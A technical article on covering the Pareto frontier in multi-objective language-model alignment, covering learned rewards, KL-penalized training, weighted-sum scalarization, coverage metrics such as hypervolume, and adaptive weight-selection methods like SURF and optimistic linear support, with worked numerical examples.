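# Covering the Pareto frontier in multi-objective alignment with noisy learned rewards

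## Several rewards, one model: the frontier and how its coverage is measured

Multi-objective alignment means training an AI system, today usually a large language model, on several qualities, or *objectives*, at once. Helpfulness and harmlessness are the standard pair, and researchers also work with humour, brevity and faithfulness to a source text. Objectives often conflict, so no single version of the model is best on all of them. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of best compromises, where improving on one objective means doing worse on another. Developers commonly look for it by sampling a set of weights, training a model on the weighted sum of the objective scores, and repeating with other weights.

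The scores also come from models, which are fitted to a finite number of noisy human judgements. A frontier found this way is based on estimates, and defining completeness for it takes some care.

### From comparisons to a learned reward

In the standard procedure, annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry model turns such picks into scores. As Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, every response i has a hidden strength p_i > 0, and a judge prefers i to j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as an exponential, p_i = e^(r_i), gives

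P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each win half of their comparisons. A response that scores 1 point higher than another wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher wins 88%, so under the model, judges sometimes pick the worse response. These probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them, and the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

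A *reward model* is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a response. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) to make the annotators' observed picks as likely as possible under the model. The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen response 2 points below.

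With several objectives, developers can repeat the exercise for each. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) distinguishes two rewards for each objective k. The *true reward* is the latent reward that generates the annotators' choices, and training never observes it. The *learned reward* is the one that maximum likelihood recovers from a finite set of those choices, and training uses it in place of the true reward.

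### Training under a penalty

The model in training is a *policy*, π: a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. Training raises its expected learned reward while a penalty holds it near the *reference policy*, π_ref, the model as it was before this stage:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average over the policy's own responses of log(π / π_ref). A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point; a small one frees it to chase reward. If the policy could be any distribution at all, the best one would have a closed form, which Li and colleagues give:

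π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Take two responses that the reference policy finds equally likely and that differ by 1 in reward. At β = 1 the optimal policy favours the better one by 2.7 to 1, and at β = 0.2 by 148 to 1. An error in the learned reward passes through the same exponential. Real policies are neural networks and cannot take on every distribution, so in practice training only approximates this optimum.

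### One prompt, two rewards

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, asked a model that accepts weights for harmlessness and helpfulness, "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" With all the weight on helpfulness, it lists deer, ducks, rabbits, elk and bear, and recommends the hobby. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses. At equal weights, it gives a list and adds that the user should check local laws and get a licence. A reward for thorough answers favours the first response and a reward for caution favours the refusal, so no single response can score highest on both. Many readers would probably prefer the response at equal weights, but that preference depends on a judgement about how to weigh the objectives, which neither reward contains.

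The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness starts in the data. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected separate comparisons for each quality and mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words as they saw fit. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had annotators rank the same two responses on each quality independently. On a question about how to become a serial killer, the more complete response ranks higher on helpfulness and lower on harmlessness. The Bradley-Terry fit must then give that response the higher reward in the helpfulness model and the lower reward in the harmlessness model.

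The fitted models can end up far apart. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on the Anthropic data, some on helpfulness, some on harmlessness and some on both. The harmlessness models chose correctly on 99% of test pairs where refusing is right, but on only 6% of pairs where answering is right. On the easy pairs of a general instruction-following test, they scored 18%, while the helpfulness models scored 87%. Guessing would give 50%, so on many of these pairs the two rewards are opposed, which is worse than being unrelated.

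The models trained on both kinds of data correctly answered only 57% of the helpfulness items and 62% of the harmlessness items that at least one specialist answered correctly. This is a harsh standard, because when two specialists disagree on a pair, one of them is always right. Still, the result is a reason to keep the rewards separate and combine them later, using weights that can be inspected.

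### The frontier

With M objectives, a policy π has a vector of expected rewards, J(π) = (J_1(π), …, J_M(π)), where J_m(π) is the average of reward m over prompts and the policy's responses. One vector *dominates* another if it is at least as high in every component and higher in at least one. For example, (0.3, 0.8) dominates (0.25, 0.7), but neither (0.3, 0.8) nor (0.8, 0.3) dominates the other. The Pareto frontier is the set of achievable vectors that no achievable vector dominates.

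A *weight vector* w = (w_1, …, w_M) gives the relative importance of the objectives as non-negative numbers that sum to one. A *scalarization* is a rule that combines the rewards and weights into a single number to maximize. *Linear scalarization* uses the weighted sum w_1 r_1 + … + w_M r_M, which replaces the single reward in the penalized objective. With weights (0.8, 0.2), the reward vector (0.8, 0.3) scores 0.70 and (0.3, 0.8) scores 0.40; with equal weights, both score 0.55. Other rules include hypervolume scalarization, which divides each reward by its weight and takes the smallest result.

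The KL penalty complicates what counts as "achievable". A policy trained under the penalty could nearly always gain reward on every objective by drifting further from the reference policy, so on rewards alone it lies inside the frontier of all possible policies. If the weights are positive and the optimization is exact, it is on the frontier of policies that drift no further than it does. One remedy is to subtract the same penalty from every objective. Because the weights sum to one, this leaves the weighted total, and therefore the training, unchanged. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) defines its frontier for language models this way and reports results with and without the penalty counted.

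### Choosing before training or after

A developer who knows the right weights needs one policy, so coverage matters only when the choice comes later. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes three situations. The weights may be known before training, they may become known after training but before the policy acts, or they may never be stated, in which case a user picks one of the available policies. The last two situations call for a *coverage set*, a set of policies that contains an optimal one for every scalarization under consideration.

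*Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) divides methods differently, classing any method that takes weights as input as "a priori", even if it takes them only at the time of use. The older division is more useful for coverage, because a model that must follow any weights a user enters has to perform well across the whole range, and its developer doesn't know those weights during training.

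*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) argues that fixing weights in advance is usually a mistake. Outcomes don't always change in proportion to the weights. In a power system, for example, doubling the weight on output need not double the output. Engineers who tune weights by trial and error see only a few of the possible policies, and they make value judgments that someone else should make. The guide cites two studies of a wet clutch, which has to engage quickly and with little loss of torque. The first used one combined reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several ways of combining the aims and found better policies than the first had reported. However, the case for choosing a compromise after training depends on which policies were trained, because users can choose only among those.

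### Measuring coverage

A frontier can contain infinitely many points, but training yields only a few solutions to approximate it. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) lists the properties people commonly want in such a set: closeness to the frontier, even distribution and wide spread.

*Hypervolume* combines these into one number. It is measured from a *reference point*, a reward vector worse than anything of interest (and unrelated to the reference policy). Each solution defines a box with the reference point at one corner and the solution at the opposite one, and hypervolume is the volume of the union of these boxes. For example, with reference point (0, 0), the solutions (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8) each define a box of area 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The boxes overlap in a square of area 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the hypervolume is 0.24 + 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.39. A third solution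 at (0.5, 0.5) would add the square between 0.3 and 0.5 on both axes, which has area 0.04. A dominated solution would add nothing.

Hypervolume is popular because it is Pareto compliant: if one set of solutions covers everything another does, but not vice versa, the first has a strictly larger hypervolume. According to *R2 v2* (2024), a paper on a competing indicator, only hypervolume and measures built on it are known to have this property. The guarantee requires a reference point far enough back to count every solution, and when neither set covers the other, the comparison can depend on where that point lies. For example, with the reference point at (0, 0), the pair above has a larger hypervolume than a single balanced policy at (0.6, 0.6), 0.39 to 0.36. With the reference point at (0.25, 0.25), the single policy has the larger hypervolume, 0.12 to 0.05.

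The second location follows a common rule given in *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026). On each objective, the rule takes the worst value among the non-dominated solutions and places the reference point below it by a tenth of their range. For these three points, that gives exactly (0.25, 0.25). Moving the reference point further away gives extreme solutions more weight. Lee and colleagues use a variant that starts from the worst value reached by any compared method, so adding one bad baseline can change every method's score. Because hypervolumes depend on the reference point, those from different papers are seldom comparable.

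*Inverted generational distance* (IGD) is the average distance from points spaced densely along the frontier to their nearest solutions. A low value means that no stretch of the frontier is far from a solution. Computing IGD requires having the frontier first. Jiang and colleagues computed it on small control problems but not for language models, because a dense enough frontier would have taken more computing than they had.

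Two further measures depend only on the spacing between solutions. With two objectives, the solutions fall in order along a curve, and the gap between each neighbouring pair is the straight-line distance between their reward vectors. The *coefficient of variation* is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, and the *gap ratio* is the largest gap divided by the smallest. Perfectly even spacing gives a coefficient of 0 and a ratio of 1, while gaps of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 give a coefficient of 0.71 and a ratio of 4. With three objectives, the frontier is a surface, and it is no longer obvious which solutions count as neighbours.

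Spacing and quality can vary independently, as two of Jiang and colleagues' benchmarks show. In a treasure-hunting task, averaging the parameters of separately trained policies gave almost perfect spacing, with a gap ratio of 1.04, but the points lay well short of the frontier and their hypervolume was a fifth lower than the best method's. In a task that trades fishing against gathering wood, five methods had nearly identical hypervolumes, between 0.239 and 0.240, while their coefficients of variation ran from 0.03 to 0.36. Doubling the scale of one reward can also reorder methods on IGD and on both spacing measures. It doubles every hypervolume, provided the reference point is rescaled too, so the ranking by hypervolume does not change.

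### Three frontiers

All of these measures take reward vectors as given, and there are three kinds of reward vector to give them.

The *true frontier* is the Pareto frontier under the true rewards. Users care about this one, but nobody can compute it. The *learned frontier* is the Pareto frontier under the reward models, and perfect optimization would find it. The *measured frontier* is the finite set of policies shown in a plot, each placed at its average learned reward over a finite batch of prompts.

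The measured frontier falls short of the learned one because the policies are few and imperfectly trained, which only more or better training can fix. Scoring the policies on a finite batch of prompts adds a separate error in their positions on the plot, which shrinks, sometimes slowly, as prompts are added. For hypervolume on coordinates scaled to between 0 and 1, Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the error from using B examples is at most JK√(log(JK/δ) / 2B) with probability at least 1 − δ, for J objectives and K policies. With two objectives, five policies, 64 examples and 95% confidence, the bound is 2.0, which is uninformative because the hypervolume cannot exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 takes about 26,500 examples. This is a worst-case bound. In Jiang and colleagues' language-model experiment, their method's hypervolume averaged 4.03 over ten batches of 64 prompts, with a standard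 deviation of 0.35. The gap ratio varied much more, averaging 2.93 with a standard deviation of 5.35, because a single unusually short gap can make it very large.

Better training or more prompts would not close the gap between the learned and the true frontier, because the same reward models would still do the scoring. Lee and colleagues saw signs of this gap when they took responses that several methods had already produced and rescored them with reward models that had not been used in training. Their own method stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context, which had done well under the original reward models, scored far worse under the new ones. The new reward models are fallible too, so this test can show that a frontier depends on its scorers but cannot locate the true one.

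A well-filled plot is therefore direct evidence only about the measured frontier, and coverage of the other two has to be inferred. It is still an open question whether policies trained on sampled weights with learned rewards cover the true frontier.

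## Which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

Training on sampled weights can cover only the parts of the frontier that are optimal for some weight vector. With a fixed list of options, linear scalarization often misses part of the frontier whatever the weights. Many alignment papers state this as a general limit, but it usually doesn't apply to a language model, because the model draws its responses at random. The geometry is the same for true and learned rewards.

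### Sliding a line across the options

With two objectives, all reward vectors with the same weighted sum w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 lie on a straight line of slope −w_1/w_2. A larger sum gives a parallel line further out, so the maximizer is the last achievable point the line touches as it slides outward. Changing the weights changes the line's slope.

Suppose a model has three possible responses to a prompt, scored on helpfulness and harmlessness: a full answer A at (1, 0), a hedged half-answer B at (0.4, 0.4) and a refusal C at (0, 1). None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto frontier. With weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, their weighted sums are w, 0.4 and 1 − w. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so B never has the highest weighted sum.

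B sits in a dent in the frontier, inside the straight line from A to C. *Optimal Scalarizations for Sublinear Hypervolume Regret* (Zhang, 2024) explains that a weighted sum's straight level lines can touch a frontier only where it protrudes. Papers usually call a frontier with such a dent non-convex or concave.

### Positive weights and zero weights

If all the weights are positive, any policy π that maximizes the weighted sum is Pareto optimal, whatever the shape of the set. If some policy π′ dominated π, then J_m(π′) ≥ J_m(π) would hold for every objective m, with strict inequality for at least one. Because every weight is positive, π′ would then have a larger weighted sum than π, contradicting the assumption that π is a maximizer.

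If a weight is zero, a policy that maximizes the weighted sum can fail to be Pareto optimal, because improving the objective with zero weight doesn't change the sum. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two of the options score (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7). These two tie when all the weight is on the first objective, so an optimizer may return the worse one. That option is only *weakly* Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative is better on every objective. If the maximizer is unique, it is Pareto optimal, because any policy that dominated it would have a weighted sum at least as high.

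### Mixing responses at random

A policy that gives response A half the time and response C the other half has average rewards of (0.5, 0.5), which beats B on both objectives. So although B is on the frontier of single responses, it is not on the frontier of policies.

The same works for any two policies π_a and π_b. Follow π_a with probability α and π_b otherwise. The result is again a policy, with response probabilities απ_a + (1 − α)π_b. Expected reward is a sum of probabilities times rewards, so on every objective

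J_m(mixture) = α J_m(π_a) + (1 − α) J_m(π_b).

The achievable set therefore contains the straight segment between any two of its points, so it is convex. By the supporting hyperplane theorem, we can draw a line (or a plane, with three objectives) through any point on its boundary so that the whole set lies on one side. At a Pareto-optimal point, at least one of these lines corresponds to non-negative weights, and the point maximizes the weighted sum with those weights.

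Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the achievable set is convex for tasks in which a policy takes many steps. Qiu and colleagues showed that with finitely many states and actions, the set is a convex polytope, a solid with flat sides, and that positive weights can find every Pareto-optimal policy. (On a curved frontier, an end point may need a zero weight.) The set remains a polytope when policies must also satisfy safety constraints, according to *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

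The frontier still has no dents when a KL penalty is added. Suppose every objective has the same penalty and the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability. Always answering A incurs a penalty of β log 3, or about 1.10β, and so does always answering C. The coin flip between them incurs only β log 1.5, or about 0.41β. In general, the penalty on a mixture is at most the average of the penalties on its parts. Each penalized objective is therefore concave, meaning that a mixture does at least as well as the average of its parts.

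*Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses the mixing argument to prove that weighted sums recover the whole frontier for language models. Its lemma states an equality, but with the KL term, a mixed policy's objective values are only guaranteed to be at least the weighted average of the original policies' values. This weaker result is enough, because adding every point that some achievable point dominates makes the set convex without changing the frontier.

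### The best policy for one prompt

Write r_w for the weighted sum of the rewards. Putting it in place of the single reward in the closed-form optimum for an unrestricted policy gives

π_w(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r_w(x, y) / β) / Z_w(x).

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a short proof of the general formula. For any policy q, substituting the definition of π_w shows that

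E_q[r_w] − β · KL(q ‖ π_ref) = −β · KL(q ‖ π_w) + β log Z_w(x).

The last term doesn't depend on q. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so π_w is the only maximizer. Because the maximizer is unique, it is Pareto-optimal even when a weight is zero, as long as every objective includes the penalty.

With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the three-response example gives:

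| Weight on helpfulness | A | B | C | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42% | 16% | 42% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 79% | 11% | 11% | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 98% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

B is never the most likely response, but it keeps some probability because removing it entirely would increase the penalty by more than it increased the reward. At β = 0.02 and equal weights, its probability falls to 0.3%. Most of the change along the frontier happens between weights 0.5 and 0.6, so evenly spaced weights would give unevenly spaced trade-offs.

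### The case against weighted sums

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that linear scalarization with fixed weights "provably fails to capture non-convex Pareto fronts". They consider this especially serious for language models because the map from a model's parameters to its expected rewards is highly non-convex.

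The first statement is correct, but the second does not imply that the frontier has a dent, because that depends on the shape of the set of achievable reward vectors, not on how the rewards vary with the model's parameters. For example, suppose a model has a single parameter θ and answers A with probability σ(θ) and C otherwise. Its expected helpfulness is an S-shaped function of θ, neither convex nor concave, yet its achievable reward vectors form a straight segment.

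Jiang and colleagues make the point for tasks with many steps, where the penalized problem is generally non-convex in the policy. It becomes strongly convex when the variables are how often the policy takes each action in each state. If the policies visit every state often enough, each weight vector then has exactly one solution, and every Pareto-optimal point is the solution for some weight vector.

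Lu and colleagues also trained the model Qwen3-8B to solve maths problems accurately, briefly and clearly, comparing weights that adapt during training with three fixed weight vectors. In one comparison that favoured accuracy, the adaptive runs averaged 80.5% accuracy and 827 tokens per answer, against 78.9% and 837 for fixed weights, and also scored higher on clarity. The adaptive method's plotted frontier dominated the fixed-weight one.

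This is evidence of a training problem rather than a dent. Even on a dented frontier, no policy can dominate one that maximizes a weighted sum with positive weights. So if another policy dominates a fixed-weight model, that model has not maximized its weighted sum, setting aside differences in KL drift and between training and test problems. With a dent, the trained models would all be undominated, but no weight vector would produce a model on some stretch of the frontier. Three weight vectors are too few to show such a gap.

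*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author, also suggests that training affects which trade-offs are reached. It compared nine existing ways of combining objectives, including a smoothed version of Chebyshev scalarization, which counts only the smallest weighted reward, measured from a fixed point, and can reach trade-offs in dents in the frontier. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy fell from its peak under eight of the methods while brevity and clarity improved, and the ninth failed to learn. On Qwen3-1.7B, with the same training procedure, only linear scalarization lost accuracy.

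A dented frontier would not explain why methods that can reach dents also failed. Lu and Jiang explain part of the pattern with a formula in which one small training step changes objective m by roughly the step size times the covariance between reward m and the combined score, taken over the model's current responses. Objectives that are easy to improve can dominate the combined score and leave a harder one with a negative covariance, which makes the harder objective fall. The Qwen3 result is therefore evidence against linear scalarization as a way of training a model, not as a description of which points are optimal. Lu and Jiang also caution that the guarantee by Lu, Herman and Yu rests on strong assumptions about randomness and numerical stability.

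### Where weighted sums do fall short

**Deterministic choices.** A system that always returns the same response to a prompt cannot mix responses. Qiu and colleagues prove that weighted sums can then miss Pareto-optimal policies, just as they miss B. Weighted sums have the same problem when developers use them to select training examples from stored responses. *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that on a dented frontier of stored responses, only the end points have the highest weighted score. Its method instead selects high-quality responses close to a chosen direction in reward space. The paper extends the objection to the frontier of trained models, but it defines that frontier by average rewards, so mixing would remove the dent. Averaging over prompts helps even a deterministic policy. Given two prompts like the one in the example, it can answer one with A and the other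 with C, for average rewards of (0.5, 0.5).

The argument also fails if the network cannot represent the mixture. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) justifies its alignment method partly by citing a result of this kind from *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023). Hu and colleagues studied two-layer linear networks that share one hidden layer across several prediction tasks. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, one network can fit every task as well as possible, and the frontier is a single point. If the layer is narrower, fitting one task better can mean fitting another worse. Hu and colleagues analysed the two extremes, a layer with one unit and a layer with one unit fewer than the number of tasks. In both, the achievable set is a union of curved surfaces, and balanced solutions can lie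 in the valleys where these surfaces meet.

One experiment tested which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach by using a model with a single hidden unit to predict the torques of three robot arms. Across 100,000 random weight vectors, the weighted-sum solutions clustered near the corners and along parts of the edges of the frontier. Two methods that combine the tasks' gradients adaptively found balanced solutions in the middle of the frontier, where the weighted sums had found none.

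As a remedy, the same paper proposes choosing at random between two networks for each input. This makes the achievable set convex, so weighted sums can reach its whole frontier. A language model already randomizes when it samples a response, but to reproduce this mixture, a single network must represent both behaviours and branch between them in the opening words. Zhong and colleagues assume that their model can represent every distribution over responses, and they call this assumption easy to satisfy. That is optimistic for their method, which trains only a small low-rank addition to a frozen model. A developer who keeps two separate models and picks one at random for each prompt gets the mixture exactly, but must store both.

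Newer tests outside language modelling give mixed results. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) trained networks to edit other networks, in one case to reduce bias in their predictions. Weighted sums produced a frontier similar to the one found by a search method that doesn't assume convexity, but they needed many more weight vectors. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a reinforcement-learning benchmark, includes problems with non-convex frontiers. Smooth Chebyshev scalarization was more robust than weighted sums on these problems, but still performed poorly when the frontier was also broken into pieces. If the objectives are ordinary expected rewards, a non-convex frontier can arise only when the policies are deterministic or too limited to mix.

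**Nearly straight frontiers.** On a straight frontier, a weighted sum can reach every point but gives little control over which one it returns. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with two options at (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). At equal weights, every mixture of the two ties, and at any other weights one of the two options wins. A KL penalty breaks the tie, but small changes in the weight can still shift the mixture a lot. In the three-response example, the odds of A against C are exp((2w − 1)/β), so odds of 3 to 1 require a weight of 0.555 when β = 0.1 and 0.5055 when β = 0.01.

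Developers can avoid this limitation by mixing policies directly. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers scoring rules in which the score always improves when one objective's average improves and the others stay the same. With K objectives, the best policy under any such rule is a mixture of at most K deterministic Pareto-optimal policies. These deterministic policies are corners of the polytope, and weighted sums can find each of them.

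**Non-linear scores within a response.** Suppose a user needs both help and caution in the same response, and values each response at the lower of its two scores. Then A and C are each worth 0, so a coin flip between them is also worth 0, while B is worth 0.4. But no weighted sum of the two original rewards favours B.

Zhong and colleagues define Chebyshev scalarization on average rewards, but for reinforcement learning they apply it to each response's rewards before averaging. The two versions can disagree. Suppose B scores 0.4 on both objectives, while A and C each score 1 on a different objective and 0 on the other. With equal weights and a target of 1 on each objective, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.3 for B and 0.5 for A and C, so the per-response version picks B. On averages, a coin flip between A and C has a shortfall of only 0.25, so it beats B. A developer who wants B can also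 add the lower of each response's two scores as a third reward. With weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, B then scores 0.4 and A and C score 0.1 each, so a weighted sum picks B.

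## Why evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced trade-offs

A weighted sum may be able to reach a whole frontier, but a developer can do only a few training runs and usually spaces their weights evenly. Several runs then often produce nearly the same policy, while long stretches of the frontier have no policy.

### Eleven runs, eight of them at the ends

Take the full answer, the half-answer and the refusal from the three-response example, again with equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1. The closed-form optimum gives these average rewards:

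| Weight on helpfulness | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness | Distance from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.484 | 0.484 | |
| 0.6 | 0.830 | 0.149 | 0.481 |
| 0.7 | 0.955 | 0.036 | 0.169 |
| 0.8 | 0.987 | 0.010 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 | 0.996 | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| 1.0 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

Weights below 0.5 mirror these with the objectives swapped. So if a developer trains policies at weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, eight of the eleven policies are within 0.06 of an end. The two gaps on either side of the middle policy make up 68% of the total length, and the largest gap is 140 times the smallest.

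Evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced trade-offs because the optimal policy depends exponentially on the weighted reward. Each 0.1 increase in the weight multiplies the odds of the full answer against the refusal by 7.4. Near equal weights, this shifts a lot of probability, but at a weight of 0.8 the odds are already 403 to 1, so further increases shift very little. With a weaker penalty, more policies cluster at the ends of the frontier, including ten of the eleven at β = 0.01. To get five evenly spaced policies at β = 0.1, the developer would need weights of about 0, 0.43, 0.50, 0.57 and 1.

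Engineers knew of this problem long before language models. In *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, Das and Dennis (1997) pointed out that even on a convex frontier, an even spread of weights does not give an even spread of points. They explained that the weights fix the slope of the frontier at the solution, so evenly spaced weights spread solutions across the frontier's range of slopes rather than evenly along its length. A nearly straight stretch has nearly the same slope throughout, so few weights land on it, however long it is.

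### Speed along the frontier

Jiang and colleagues turn this into a quantity that can be calculated. With two objectives, let w be the weight on the first and J(w) the vector of objective values that the best policy for w achieves. As w goes from 0 to 1, J(w) travels along the frontier, and its *traversal speed* is

v(w) = ‖dJ/dw‖,

the distance covered per unit of weight. Adding up the speed from 0 to w gives the length covered so far, s(w), and Φ(w) = s(w)/s(1) is the fraction of the frontier covered. For N equal segments, the right weights are those at which Φ equals 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1.

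For a single prompt and an unrestricted policy, the speed has an exact formula:

v(w) = √(w² + (1 − w)²) · Var_w(r_1 − r_2) / β,

where Var_w is the variance over the responses of the optimal policy for w. It applies to the penalized objectives, J_m = E[r_m] − β · KL, and a short argument leads to it:

- The policy for w maximizes wJ_1 + (1 − w)J_2, so small changes to the policy leave this sum unchanged to first order. Hence w · dJ_1/dw + (1 − w) · dJ_2/dw = 0.
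- The penalty cancels in J_1 − J_2, leaving the average of r_1 − r_2. Raising w shifts probability towards responses with a large r_1 − r_2, and the average rises at the rate Var_w(r_1 − r_2)/β.
- Solving the two equations gives dJ_1/dw = (1 − w)Var_w/β and dJ_2/dw = −w Var_w/β. The length of that vector is v(w).

The square root stays between 0.71 and 1, so most of the variation in speed comes from the variance. A policy has a high variance and moves fast when it divides its answers between a helpful response and a harmless one, and it hardly moves when it nearly always gives the same response. In the example, the speed is 6.0 at equal weights, 0.83 at a weight of 0.7 and 0.03 at a weight of 1.

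The table above lists rewards without the penalty, so the formula does not describe exactly the same curve. The difference is small here, with weights between 0.4 and 0.6 covering 67% of the penalized frontier and 68% of the reward-only one.

### Finding the weights while training

For most problems, the formula is circular, because computing the speed requires the optimal policies that the weights are supposed to find. Jiang and colleagues' algorithm, SURF (Sampling Uniformly along the Pareto Front), therefore estimates the speed and trains the policies together. It starts from N + 1 evenly spaced weights and repeats these steps:

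1. Train each policy for a while at its current weight, continuing from where the last round left it.
2. Measure the straight-line distance between each pair of neighbouring objective vectors, and add the distances up from one end.
3. Draw a smooth increasing curve through these running totals and divide by the overall total. This gives an estimate of Φ.
4. Blend the new estimate with the old one, giving the new one a share α, so that a noisy round cannot move the weights too far.
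5. Read off the weights at which the blended curve equals 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1, and use them in the next round.

Adjusting the weights evens out the spacing in the three-response example, even with only five policies. At weights 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the four gaps between consecutive penalized objective vectors are 0.03, 0.68, 0.68 and 0.03, so the first quarter of the weight range covers only 2% of the total length. With exact solutions, straight-line interpolation and no blending, three rounds of adjustment move the second weight from 0.25 to 0.37, then 0.42, then 0.43. The fourth weight moves toward 0.5 by the same amounts, and the gaps end up nearly equal.

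The convergence theorem bounds the sum of the largest error in the estimate of Φ and a multiple of the remaining training error. After t rounds, this sum is at most (1 − α/4)^t times its starting value, plus a floor of order 1/N². The floor exists because straight chords are shorter than the curve they approximate, and doubling the number of segments cuts this shortfall to about a quarter. The coefficient of variation of the gaps then shrinks at least as fast as 1/N.

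The theorem covers two objectives and linear scalarization, and it assumes that the problem becomes strongly convex after a change of variables and that each round trains the policies well enough. It also requires N to grow with the ratio of the fastest speed to the slowest, raised to the power 1.5. In the three-response example that ratio is about 226, so N would be about 3,400, ignoring constant factors. Training that many language models is impractical, so for a handful of policies the theorem gives reason to expect improvement but doesn't guarantee it. In a controlled test with 25 to 40 segments, Jiang and colleagues kept the frontier fixed and varied only how unevenly the weights traversed it. The error of the first estimate grew roughly in proportion to the unevenness, while the final error barely depended on it.

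With three objectives, area takes the place of length. The paper defines the corresponding density but leaves an algorithm for future work.

The one-prompt formula can also be used with estimated rewards when the true ones are unknown. Suppose there are A possible responses, and each of T samples returns a noisy reading of both rewards for one of them. A developer can put the average readings into the formula and compute the weights before training anything. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the samples are spread evenly over the responses, the error in Φ is, with probability at least 1 − δ, of order √(A log(A/δ) / T) / s(1). Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and a short frontier requires more samples than a long one. The bound suits a fixed set of responses, but a language model can produce far more distinct texts than anyone could sample, and human comparisons don't give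 direct readings of the reward.

### Even spacing or near-optimal value

*Optimistic linear support* (OLS) is an older method that also chooses weights adaptively, but its aim is to find a *convex coverage set*, which contains an optimal solution for every weighted sum of the objectives. Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek (2015) argue in *Computing Convex Coverage Sets for Faster Multi-objective Coordination* that such a set is sufficient for a large class of problems and can be computed more efficiently than one that covers the full Pareto frontier.

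For a fixed policy, the weighted sum wJ_1 + (1 − w)J_2 is a straight line when plotted against w. With several policies, the highest line at each weight gives the best available value, and together these form a chain of straight pieces. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes how Optimistic Linear Support (OLS) uses the *corner weights*, where two pieces meet. The best achievable value is a convex function of w, so the gap between it and each piece is largest at one end of the piece, and only the corners need checking. OLS estimates how much a new policy could improve the value at each corner, trains a policy at the corner with the largest estimated improvement, and adds its line, which creates new corners.

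In the three-response example, the lines for the policies trained at weights 0 and 1 cross at 0.5. Training a third policy at that weight creates corners at about 0.42 and 0.58. The three policies then come within 0.03 of the best achievable penalized value at every weight, so a user who knows the right weights would gain little from a fourth. But someone who wants to compare the options before choosing has only a mostly helpful model, a mostly cautious one and one in between, with gaps of about 0.7 on either side of the middle one.

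With finitely many states and actions and no KL penalty, the method has only finitely many corners to visit. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) uses this to prove that its corner-weight method finishes. A KL penalty makes the frontier curved, so new corners keep appearing and the developer has to stop at some tolerance. That tolerance is harder to judge with neural networks because, as *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, deep Q-learning has no bound on how far its policies are from optimal.

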